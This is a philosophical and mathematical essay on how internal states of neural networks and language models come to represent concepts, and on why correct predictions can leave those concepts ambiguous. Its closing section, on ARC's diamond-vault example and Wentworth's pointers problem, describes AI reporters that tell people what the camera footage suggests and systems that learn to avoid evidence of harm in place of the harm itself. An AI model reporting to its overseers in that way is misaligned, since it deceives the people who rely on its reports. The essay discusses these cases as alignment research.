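Ruth Millikan and others explain how an internal state can be wrong by appealing to functions like the heart's. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it.

For Millikan, what a state represents depends on the part of the system that uses it. A frog has a state that fires when something small and dark moves past its eyes, and its tongue then shoots out. This fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there, so the state means "frog food". If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet as food. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this approach to monkeys' alarm calls, where a call's content depends on when the listeners' response would help them survive.

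Karen Neander focuses instead on what causes the state. In toads, natural selection favoured a state that small, dark, moving things reliably cause, so on her view the state represents small, dark, moving things. A toad that snaps at a pellet has therefore represented it correctly, but is unlucky that it isn't food.

The main objection to these theories is that the same history of selection supports both answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and describes a consensus that none is convincing. Paul Pietroski illustrated the objection with the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some kimu an internal state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia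 of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, according to Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, while Pietroski thinks it counts against her theory.

Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. He holds that a state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system succeeds at its task. This makes the approach easier to apply to networks, though we then have to decide what a network's task is.

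Goldstein and Levinstein think that training acts on a network much as natural selection acts on a species. Training keeps weights that lower the loss, so the function of a set of weights is its role in lowering the loss. They argue that the comparison holds even though training is not random in the way mutation is, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

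In the main stage of a language model's training, the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next word. (A later stage usually depends on ratings of the model's answers.) One could conclude that the model's states have no function except prediction. The function of a state that fires for horses would then be to make words like "saddle" more likely in the right places. If the predictions were correct, the state would have performed its function and couldn't be wrong about anything. Murray Shanahan has similarly argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences.

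On the opposing view, a state can have the function of tracking horses because it lowers the loss *by* tracking horses. Natural selection favors traits only for their effect on reproduction, yet the heart's function is to pump blood. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a similar point about truth in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. People are partly products of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet they track the truth about some things. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that it is a mistake to infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself.

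This argument seems right, but it leaves open which functions a state has. People write about unicorns, and they write false things about horses. Where the text and the facts differ, the loss depends on the text. So a state that lowers the loss might have the function of tracking what people write about horses, rather than what is true of them.

The loss can sometimes give us a reason to call a misfire an error. Suppose a language model's horse state fired for 1,000 passages during training. It lowered the loss by 0.1 on each of 980 passages about horses, and raised it by 0.3 on each of 20 passages about cows at night. In total it lowered the loss by 98 and raised it by 6, so training kept the state because it helped with the horse passages, even though it hurt with the others. This is a reason to say that the state means "horse" and that firing for cows is an error. We would not have this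 reason if cows at night never came up in training, or if another part of the network always made up for the misfires. Once a model predicts perfectly, its misfires no longer raise the loss, so any evidence of this kind has to come from earlier in its training.

### Roles and interpretations

Ned Block and other defenders of causal-role theories think a state gets its meaning from its place in the whole system. A state might mean "horse" because pictures of horses activate it, it leads the model to predict hooves and not feathers, and it leads to the word "horse" in the output.

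One objection is that different sets of things could stand in the same relations to each other. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, a model that had learned only from text. Patel and Pavlick gave it small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of only some directions, such as north and east, GPT-3 could also name the others. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned how the directions relate to each other, and that the examples in the prompt showed it which word went with which direction.

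Role may also be too easy to match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a recent proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. The disjunction problem remains. If a state's role includes everything that triggers it, then dark cows are part of its role and therefore part of its meaning.

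Donald Davidson and Dennett start from the whole system instead of single states. In Dennett's view, something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its information and purposes. Davidson held that an interpreter has to assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true to make sense of any of them. Errors are possible, but only against a background of true beliefs. Suppose a model recognizes horses in daylight, describes them correctly, and changes its answer when we brighten the picture of the cow. The best interpretation is that it mistook the cow for a horse.

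The main objection is that several interpretations may make sense of the same behaviour equally well, as W. V. Quine argued about translating an unknown language. It is also unclear how much an interpretation of the whole model reveals about any particular state inside it.

Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who defends attributing beliefs to language models on roughly Dennett's grounds, concedes that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could rationalize any behaviour. He thinks we need a standard of rationality to rule them out, and that the standard can be exact in simple decision problems. A belief should summarize all the information the model has about the uncertain fact. Suppose a model chooses treatments for patients. Among patients to whom it assigns the same probability of being ill, its choices shouldn't vary with who is really ill. If they do, the model is using information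 that its supposed belief leaves out. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions.

He also asks whose beliefs these are, because different prompts can make the same model act as characters who contradict each other. If the model is a platform for many agents, these contradictions are no more surprising than disagreements between two people. If it is a single agent behind all the characters, the contradictions may be evidence that it has no coherent beliefs.

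### Criteria for representations and beliefs

Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content, but people who study networks still need criteria they can use. Jacqueline Harding proposed three in 2023, which Geiger and colleagues summarize. On her account, a state represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

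An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The second condition is needed because a probe might detect information that the network doesn't use. The third distinguishes a representation from a mere sign, such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it. For example, a language model should expect "apples" rather than "apple" after "I ate these". If researchers change the state that seems to mark "these" as plural, and "apple" becomes more likely, then the model uses the state, which now misrepresents the word as singular.

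Harding's criteria don't solve the disjunction problem, however. The horse state carries information about horses, and also about "horse or cow in the dark". The model uses the state the same way on either description. We could also make the state misrepresent on either description by switching it on for a picture of a car. The criteria rule out many bad candidates, but they don't distinguish between two properties that nearly coincide.

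Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a more specific kind of state, one that marks claims as true or false and so could count as a belief. A state can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The state should be right about most claims in areas where we would expect the model to know the answer, because we attribute true beliefs to a model to explain why it does well. Herrmann and Levinstein decided against requiring only reasonable beliefs, because a reasonable false belief wouldn't explain success, and it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet.

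They also require coherence. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a claim should not change how it is marked. The marking should also be consistent for combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Otherwise we would be measuring a reaction to the wording, and there would be no good answer to what the model believes.

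Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work for statements about cities, numbers and people. This matters partly because we could then check our method on settled questions and use it to find out what the model believes about unsettled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth.

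The last standard is use, because beliefs are supposed to guide what a system does. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein don't need a separate standard for misrepresentation, since a state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

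No single standard is enough to show that a state represents truth. A test of accuracy has to use claims we already know to be true or false, and the true ones also tend to have other properties, such as being easy to verify online or having the support of scientists. Common misconceptions can help us separate truth from popular opinion, but it is much harder to find settled claims on which the truth and expert opinion differ. Coherence isn't enough because a state that tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also be coherent. The four standards together rule out many properties that the state could represent, but they may still leave several.

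Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets their standards. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each of the main theories of content, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. Their argument is good evidence that some states represent something, but it is less helpful for determining what a particular state represents, since a state can count as a representation under two theories and have different content under each, as happens with Millikan's and Neander's.

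### A network that is almost right about sameness

Geiger and colleagues show that the disjunction problem remains even when we know everything about how a network works. Their example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network is given two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs are alike in one respect, which is whether the objects within each pair match. The answer is yes for a pair of stars and a pair of circles, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a star with a square and a moon with a circle, because neither pair matches. It is no for a pair of stars and a moon with a circle, because only the first pair matches.

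Let $a_1$ to $a_4$ be the objects, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The obvious algorithm is

$$b_1=[a_1=a_2],\qquad b_2=[a_3=a_4],\qquad c=[b_1=b_2],$$

where $c$ is the answer. Now consider a network that almost follows it. Suppose there are 20 shapes, so that there are 400 possible ordered pairs, of which 20 match. The network has a state for the second pair that is on for all 20 matching pairs and off for 379 of the others. But it is also on for an oval followed by a circle. Whenever this pair comes second, the network gives the wrong answer. That happens for 400 of the 160,000 possible inputs, so the network is right 99.75% of the time.

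| Second pair | "Same" | "Same, or oval then circle" | The network's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| star, star | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| star, moon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| circle, oval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oval, circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We could naturally say that the state means "same" and is wrong about one pair, or we could replace $b_2$ with the contrived rule in the third column. The resulting algorithm matches the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong. Geiger and colleagues hold, roughly, that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm matches the network's result under every permitted intervention. By this definition, the network implements the contrived algorithm and only approximates the simple one. On the contrived description, the network still sometimes fails the task, but the state is never wrong. They conclude that a state like this can misrepresent only if we may sometimes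 prefer a description that fits the network less well.

One reason they suggest for preferring the simple description is that the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error. If more training would remove the exception, then "same" is a kind of ideal that the network is moving towards. We could test whether it would by training the network further. But the direction of the correction depends on the training labels. If an oval and a circle were labelled as a match, training would preserve the exception. The argument also doesn't apply to a network that won't be trained further, because that network isn't moving towards any ideal.

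They also suggest that simpler algorithms may explain and predict more. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and we now use arrows that point up or down. We can use the simple algorithm to predict the child's answers, but not a list of answers for each pair of shapes. This is a good reason to prefer "same" to a list, but not to "same, or oval then circle", which makes the same predictions about arrows. The simple description also isn't shorter if we want to describe the network exactly, because we need about nine bits to pick out one pair from 400 whether we call that pair a mistake or part of the rule.

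The two descriptions differ more in what they lead us to expect if something changes. If the exception is a mistake, other networks trained from different random starting weights will probably make different mistakes. If they all make this one, there is probably a reason for it. Perhaps they also confuse circles with ovals in the other order, and rectangles with squares. Then the state may mean "looks alike", which is simple and fits every case. The networks would have an accurate concept, but the wrong one for the task.

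So the case for the simple description is strongest when the exceptions are few, scattered and easy to train away. These facts about how the network learns matter because we want to predict what it will do next. Geiger and colleagues accept that if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, a causal match seems to be all we could ask for.

Correct answers can also hide a mistake. Suppose the network mistakes an oval followed by a circle for a matching pair in both positions, and we show it that pair twice. It registers both pairs as matching, compares them, and correctly answers that the relation is the same. It has made two mistakes on the simple description but none on the contrived one. Further training on this input would not correct the network, because its answer was right.

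## Mathematical proof: why correct predictions leave concepts open

W. V. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions about every possible observation and still contradict each other. In 1975 he gave the simple example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new version contradicts the original, because in it electrons contain atoms, but it predicts the same reading on every instrument. Quine thought this case harmless because translating one word as the other reconciles the two versions. The cases that matter are pairs of theories that no such translation can reconcile. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, because the observations don't determine the theory.

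In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that translation has a similar problem. A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit", because one is never present without the other. She could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the word she takes for "same" might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that several translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. Researchers who label a network's internal states face a similar problem, though they can also look inside the network.

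Quine's arguments were informal. For learning systems there are now proofs, which also help to show what extra information would remove the ambiguity.

### Latent variables that mix size and brightness

Suppose a model learns to generate pictures of discs whose size and brightness vary independently. Let $z_1$ be a disc's size and $z_2$ its brightness, each measured in standard deviations from the average, with both following a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The obvious model draws $z_1$ and $z_2$ at random and turns them into a picture. Researchers call its representation disentangled, because each latent variable stands for one property.

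Now consider a rival model with the latents

$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

which are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees. Big, bright discs have a high $w_1$, and small, bright discs have a high $w_2$. Both new latents have variance $(1+1)/2=1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. For Gaussian variables built in this way, zero covariance means independence. The rival can therefore draw $w_1$ and $w_2$ exactly as the obvious model draws $z_1$ and $z_2$. It then computes the size as $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$ and the brightness as $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$, and produces a picture. The two models give every picture the same probability, so no number of pictures could tell us which one is right.

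Each new latent has a correlation of 0.71 with each old one (or −0.71, for $w_2$ and size). If we mistook $w_1$ for size and called a disc "large" whenever $w_1$ was positive, we would be right only 75% of the time. A linear probe that reads both $w_1$ and $w_2$ can still recover size exactly, but neither latent alone stands for a property we have a word for. As with Miller's "Minnesotan" weather, each set of variables looks like a mixture when described in terms of the other.

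Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem doesn't depend on the bell curve. Suppose there are $d>1$ independent latents with density $p(\mathbf z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(\mathbf z)$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf z$, but

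$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

almost everywhere. In words, a change in any one of the old latents changes all the new ones. We can build such a function by replacing each latent with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotating, and converting back.

A representation that is disentangled for $\mathbf z$ must therefore be entangled for $f(\mathbf z)$, and a learner given only the pictures can't determine which set of latents produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with infinite data. It also cites a similar result from 1999 about recovering independent sources from their nonlinear mixtures.

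### Three ways to read five digits

In neuro-symbolic systems, engineers choose the concepts in advance and supply the correct rule for using them. A neural network reads the concepts from an input such as an image, and the fixed logical rule turns them into an answer. Engineers usually grade only the answer, because labels for the concepts are expensive.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tried this with handwritten digits from 0 to 4 in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*. A single network read each digit in a pair separately and had to name it, but its training depended only on whether the two named digits added up to the right sum. The training data contained just four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6.

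Let $n(d)$ be the name that the network gives to images of the digit $d$, and suppose it can only use the names 0 to 4. From 0+0=0 we get $n(0)=0$, and then 0+1=1 gives $n(1)=1$. The other two sums require

$$n(3)=5-n(2),\qquad n(4)=6-n(2).$$

Since $n(4)$ can't be more than 4, $n(2)$ must be at least 2. It also can't be more than 4, so it must be 2, 3, or 4.

| Naming | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Answer to 2+3 | Answer to 2+4 | Answer to 3+4 |
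|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three namings get every training sum right, but the two wrong ones fail on 3+4, which was not in the training data. Under a wrong naming, each 2 makes the total too high and each 3 or 4 makes it too low by the same amount. The answer to a new pair is right only if these errors cancel. Of the eleven pairs missing from the training data, the wrong namings get only 1+1 right.

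In the experiments, three types of neuro-symbolic system got at least 90% of the familiar sums right but named only about 43% of the digits correctly. On new sums, their accuracy was barely above zero. Both wrong namings misread every 2, 3 and 4, so they would get half the digits right if the four training sums were equally common. The 43% is close to that, which suggests that the systems had usually learned something like one of these namings. The systems were also very confident about the digits, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 70 percentage points on average. For sums the difference was only one or two points, so checking the calibration of the answers would not have revealed that the concepts were wrong.

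### Counting the shortcuts

This kind of failure is called a reasoning shortcut, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a formal definition. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, such as the pair of digits, and let $\beta$ be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Let $\alpha$ be the function that takes the true concepts to the ones the network reports. Then $\alpha$ is a shortcut if

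$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(g)\neq g \text{ for some } g.$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of functions that pass the test on the training data, minus one for the correct function. For the five digits, there are two shortcuts. If a task has no shortcuts, and a system can't do equally well by dividing probability among readings that give different answers, then any system that fits the data as well as possible has the correct concepts.

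In the digit example, the training data were too narrow. Adding the sum 0+2=2 would force $n(2)$ to be 2, and the names of 3 and 4 would follow. But more data doesn't always help. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, and the training data contain all four combinations. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always give the right answer.

There are even more shortcuts if the network sees both binary digits at once. The combinations 00 and 11 both have the answer "same", so the network can read each of them as either 00 or 11 and still answer correctly. That gives four possibilities. The combinations 01 and 10 also give four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

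The survey's main practical example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop at the right times. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians. The digit study also tested a system on real dashcam images. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 72 out of 100 for choosing actions and 34 for recognising concepts. Because its choice of actions was far from perfect, this result is weaker evidence about perfect predictors than the digit example.

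### When renaming is enough

An obvious repair is to show the trained network some labelled examples and rename its concepts. This works whenever the wrong naming is one-to-one, as in the network that swaps 0 and 1 or Quine's theory with "electron" and "molecule" exchanged.

Renaming can't repair either of the wrong namings of the five digits, because each gives two digits the same name, and any new name would still apply to both. One gives the name 3 to both 2 and 4, and the other gives the name 1 to both 1 and 3. (A network that predicts legal moves in a game might similarly merge positions that allow the same next moves.) The digit network's earlier activations may still distinguish the digits, in which case researchers could train a new probe on those activations.

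A similar distinction applies to latent variables. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) restates two definitions of identifiability, the extent to which the data fix a model's latents. Under strong identifiability, two models that fit the data can differ only in the order, scale and starting points of their latents, so a researcher just has to match each latent to a name. Under weak identifiability, they can also differ by a matrix that mixes the latents, as the two disc models do, so the researcher has to undo the mixing before naming the latents.

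### The same data with the causes reversed

A model can also predict its data perfectly and have cause and effect backwards. Suppose a factory's logs record whether a valve is open and whether an alarm is on. The valve is open and the alarm is on in 40% of the readings, and the valve is closed and the alarm is off in another 40%. The valve is open with the alarm off in 10%, and the alarm is on with the valve closed in the other 10%.

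At least three models fit these figures. In the first, the valve is open half the time and controls how often the alarm is on, which is 80% of the time when the valve is open and 20% when it is closed. In the second, the alarm is on half the time and affects the valve, which is open 80% of the time when the alarm is on and 20% when it is off. In the third, neither affects the other. In 60% of readings, a hidden controller either opens the valve and turns the alarm on or closes the valve and turns the alarm off, with equal chances. In the rest, the valve and the alarm each depend on a separate coin toss.

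| | Valve affects alarm | Alarm affects valve | Hidden controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on, in readings with the valve open | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alarm on, if someone forces the valve open | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Valve open, in readings with the alarm on | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Valve open, if someone forces the alarm on | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The three models are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probabilities for everything in the logs, but they are not interventionally equivalent, because they give different predictions for what would happen if somebody intervened. An internal state that represents "the valve is setting off the alarm" could be right if the valve affects the alarm, but would be wrong in the other two cases.

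Observing more variables sometimes reveals more about causes. If two switches vary independently but each is correlated with the same lamp, the lamp probably doesn't move the switches, since a common cause would normally make them correlated with each other. Observing only the valve and the alarm provides no such clue.

### What removes the ambiguity, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the digit task, labelling the 2s is enough, because the sums then determine which digits are 3s and 4s. But a flexible network that reads a whole scene at once could learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and the wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, which means over a million labelled combinations for 20 yes-or-no concepts. In the survey's comparison of methods, concept labels prevented all shortcuts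 on the arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on the driving images.

Labels for something other than the concept help less. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a network trained on class labels can at best recover the relevant latents up to linear mixing. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a related theorem for language models that predict the next word. If the possible next words are diverse enough and the text almost determines the underlying concepts, the model's activations are a linear mixture of each concept's log probability given the text. If these assumptions hold, a language model would be rather like the rival disc model, with the information about each concept present but mixed with the others.

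Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Suppose we also grade the digit network on products. The product 2×3=6 rules out the naming that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 1 and 2, because 4×1 is 4. But it doesn't rule out the naming that reads them as 3, 2 and 3, because 3×2 is also 6. We can rule that one out with 2×4=8, because it would give 3×3=9. Every task needs its own labels, and it isn't always obvious which tasks will help. Marconato and colleagues describe another set of sums for which adding the task of saying which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut.

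Interventions settle the question about the valve, since forcing it open and then forcing the alarm on would distinguish all three models. They can also help with latents. If we photograph the same disc twice and change only its brightness, one latent changes in the obvious model and both change in the rival. This favours the obvious model if we assume that such a change should affect only one latent. However, these interventions require changing one thing at a time, which is often impossible for things like planets and diseases.

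An auxiliary variable, such as the time of day of each picture, can sometimes replace an intervention. Suppose size and brightness are always independent, but in the evening the variance of size rises to 4. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ each have variance $(4+1)/2=2.5$, and their covariance is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$, so their correlation is −0.6. Requiring the latents to be independent at every time of day therefore rules out the rotated ones.

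Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2020. Nobody has to label concepts or touch the discs, but the auxiliary variable must change the latents in enough different ways, and the independence assumption must be true. If big discs are brighter than small ones in the evening, that assumption is false and the method could choose the wrong latents. Work on natural latents instead puts conditions on the latents themselves, so that different models' latents can be translated into each other.

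If none of these remedies is practical, people may still be able to detect the ambiguity. In the digit study, Marconato and colleagues trained several networks to get the sums right while disagreeing about the digits as much as possible. Where the networks disagreed, the combined system became less confident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on digits fell from about 70 percentage points to about 37. This method requires training five to ten networks instead of one and doesn't correct the concepts, but it shows people which concepts they shouldn't trust.

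### Real learners don't choose at random

One reply to these proofs is that a real network has an inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data. For example, a disc's size might be easier for a network to compute than a mixture of size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice. But they point out that the bias has to suit the data, because a tendency to learn one set of latents helps only if those latents produced the pictures.

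They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using methods designed to encourage disentanglement, and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. The biases may sometimes work, but it can be hard to tell when they have.

A bias can also favour the wrong concepts. Both wrong namings of the digits use four names, while the correct one uses five. Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic systems often merge concepts this way. If training favours fewer names, it will favour a wrong naming here. The reply is right that the proofs don't predict what a network will learn, but we need separate evidence about the network's bias before we can infer correct concepts from correct predictions.

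The proofs show that wrong concepts are possible, but not how common they are. Of the 16 ways to solve the task with two binary digits, 15 are shortcuts, but this doesn't mean that a network has a 15 in 16 chance of learning one. The survey cites many benchmarks on which shortcuts occur, but says that their frequency in real applications is difficult to gauge. Some benchmarks make shortcuts unusually likely. For example, the designers of the digit task chose its four sums so that shortcuts would exist.

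A model trained on varied data in effect learns many tasks at once, and each task may rule out some wrong concepts. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* proves, for its own formal task, that satisfying a set of true constraints guarantees the right structure exactly when no other structure satisfies them. It is an open question how close a large language model's training data come to ruling out every wrong version of any particular concept.

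## Mathematical proof: when concepts can be translated between models

When two models make the same predictions with different latent variables, we can sometimes work out one set of variables from the other, as with the two models of the discs. This is harder if one model merges things that the other keeps apart, like the network that gave the digits 2 and 4 the same name. There are now theorems about when a translation must exist and what a good predictor has to keep track of.

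### The diamond and the camera

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, asks what it would take for an AI system to learn what a person values. People care about things like trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, because they aren't in the person's sense data. Suppose the system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. She hates mass killings, but she can rank a world lower for one only if the pictures contain evidence of it. The system may therefore learn that she objects to evidence of killings, such as news reports, rather than to the killings themselves.

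To do better, the system's objective would have to depend on the killings themselves, not on her estimate of them. But "killing" is a variable in her model, and the system has a different model. Wentworth's problem is to identify which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to her latent variables, if any do. Sometimes a variable corresponds to nothing. If a person cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, her model has a variable for it even though ghosts don't exist. The system may predict badly if it adopts her model, but if it keeps its own, the things she cares about may not be defined in it.

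ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) has a simpler example. An AI system operates a vault that contains a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions for which the forecast looks good. One series of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, so that the footage looks fine. To forecast that footage correctly, a perfect predictor would probably need an internal state that tracks the theft.

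ARC considers training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the right answers in cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" would convert the predictor's internal state into human terms and report the theft. A "human simulator" would predict what a person would believe after watching the footage and answer that the diamond is safe.

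This is the same ambiguity as in the digit task, and ARC looked for ways to resolve it other than adding labels. Training could favour simple reporters, but the simulator only needs a model of a person, while the translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. Training could also favour fast reporters, since a translator can reuse the predictor's computation, but ARC describes ways for a simulator to do the same. In the report, ARC didn't find a method that it expected to work in the worst case.

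### A condition that guarantees translation

Both problems would be easier if we knew in advance that the other model contained something to translate. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that this is guaranteed under certain conditions.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They assign the same probability to every combination of values, but their latents, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$, may be completely different. Each latent has to explain everything that the two observables have in common. For any value $\lambda$ of the latent, this means

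$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. All she knows about Bob's latent is that it satisfies mediation.

The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, meaning she could work it out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

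Temperature is the standard example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either state alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one region provide practically no information about those in the other, so temperature also mediates. Both conditions hold to an extremely good approximation.

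The "if" half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that she can calculate it as either $f_1(X_1)$ or $f_2(X_2)$ and always get the same result. Fix a value of Bob's latent. Since his latent mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that value, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Let $p$ be the probability, given Bob's value, that $f_1(X_1)$ takes some particular value. Since $f_2(X_2)$ always equals $f_1(X_1)$, the probability that both take that value is also $p$. But because they are independent, it must be $p^2$. So $p=p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1, and Alice's latent can have only one value once Bob's is fixed.

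For the "only if" half, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she could work it out from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use $X_2$, so a guarantee that covers both choices requires redundancy.

Alice has to plan for a Bob whose only "concept" is a complete record of half the data, because some models do memorise their data and the guarantee assumes nothing else about Bob. If Alice knew more about him, a weaker condition might be enough. Mediation also matters for Alice's latent, because without it she could satisfy the guarantee with a latent that always has the same value, which is a function of anything.

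This partly helps with the discs. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are photographs of the same disc against two unrelated backgrounds. Each photograph reveals the disc's size and brightness, and these explain everything the photographs have in common, so size and brightness together are a natural latent. Any other latent that explains what the photographs have in common must determine both. But the rotated pair, $w_1$ and $w_2$, is also a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that we can translate between the two pairs, but it gives no reason to prefer size to $w_1$.

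### A thousand flips, twice

Real concepts are rarely perfectly redundant, so the theorem also has an approximate form, which measures errors in bits of entropy. For two variables $A$ and $B$, $H(A\mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and something already certain has none.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. A much cruder variable is whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails (its median, if heads count as 1 and tails as 0). Carol can determine this exactly from the first batch and can usually guess it correctly from the second.

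The quality of the guess depends on how lopsided the second batch is. Using a normal approximation, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Heads in the second batch | Chance that the first was mostly heads | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 520 | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| 550 | 99% | 0.09 bits |
| 600 | over 99.99% | 0.00 bits |

With a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so most second batches are nowhere near 500. Averaged over all 1,001 possibilities, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits. This is the redundancy error. The approximate theorem then gives

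$$H(\text{majority}\mid\text{bias})\le \epsilon_{\text{mediation}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}}=0+2(0.058)\approx 0.12\ \text{bits}.$$

So someone whose model contains only the bias can tell Carol which side came up more often, with an average uncertainty of at most 0.12 bits. The redundancy error from the first batch is zero, so counting the two batches' errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is fairly close to the actual value.

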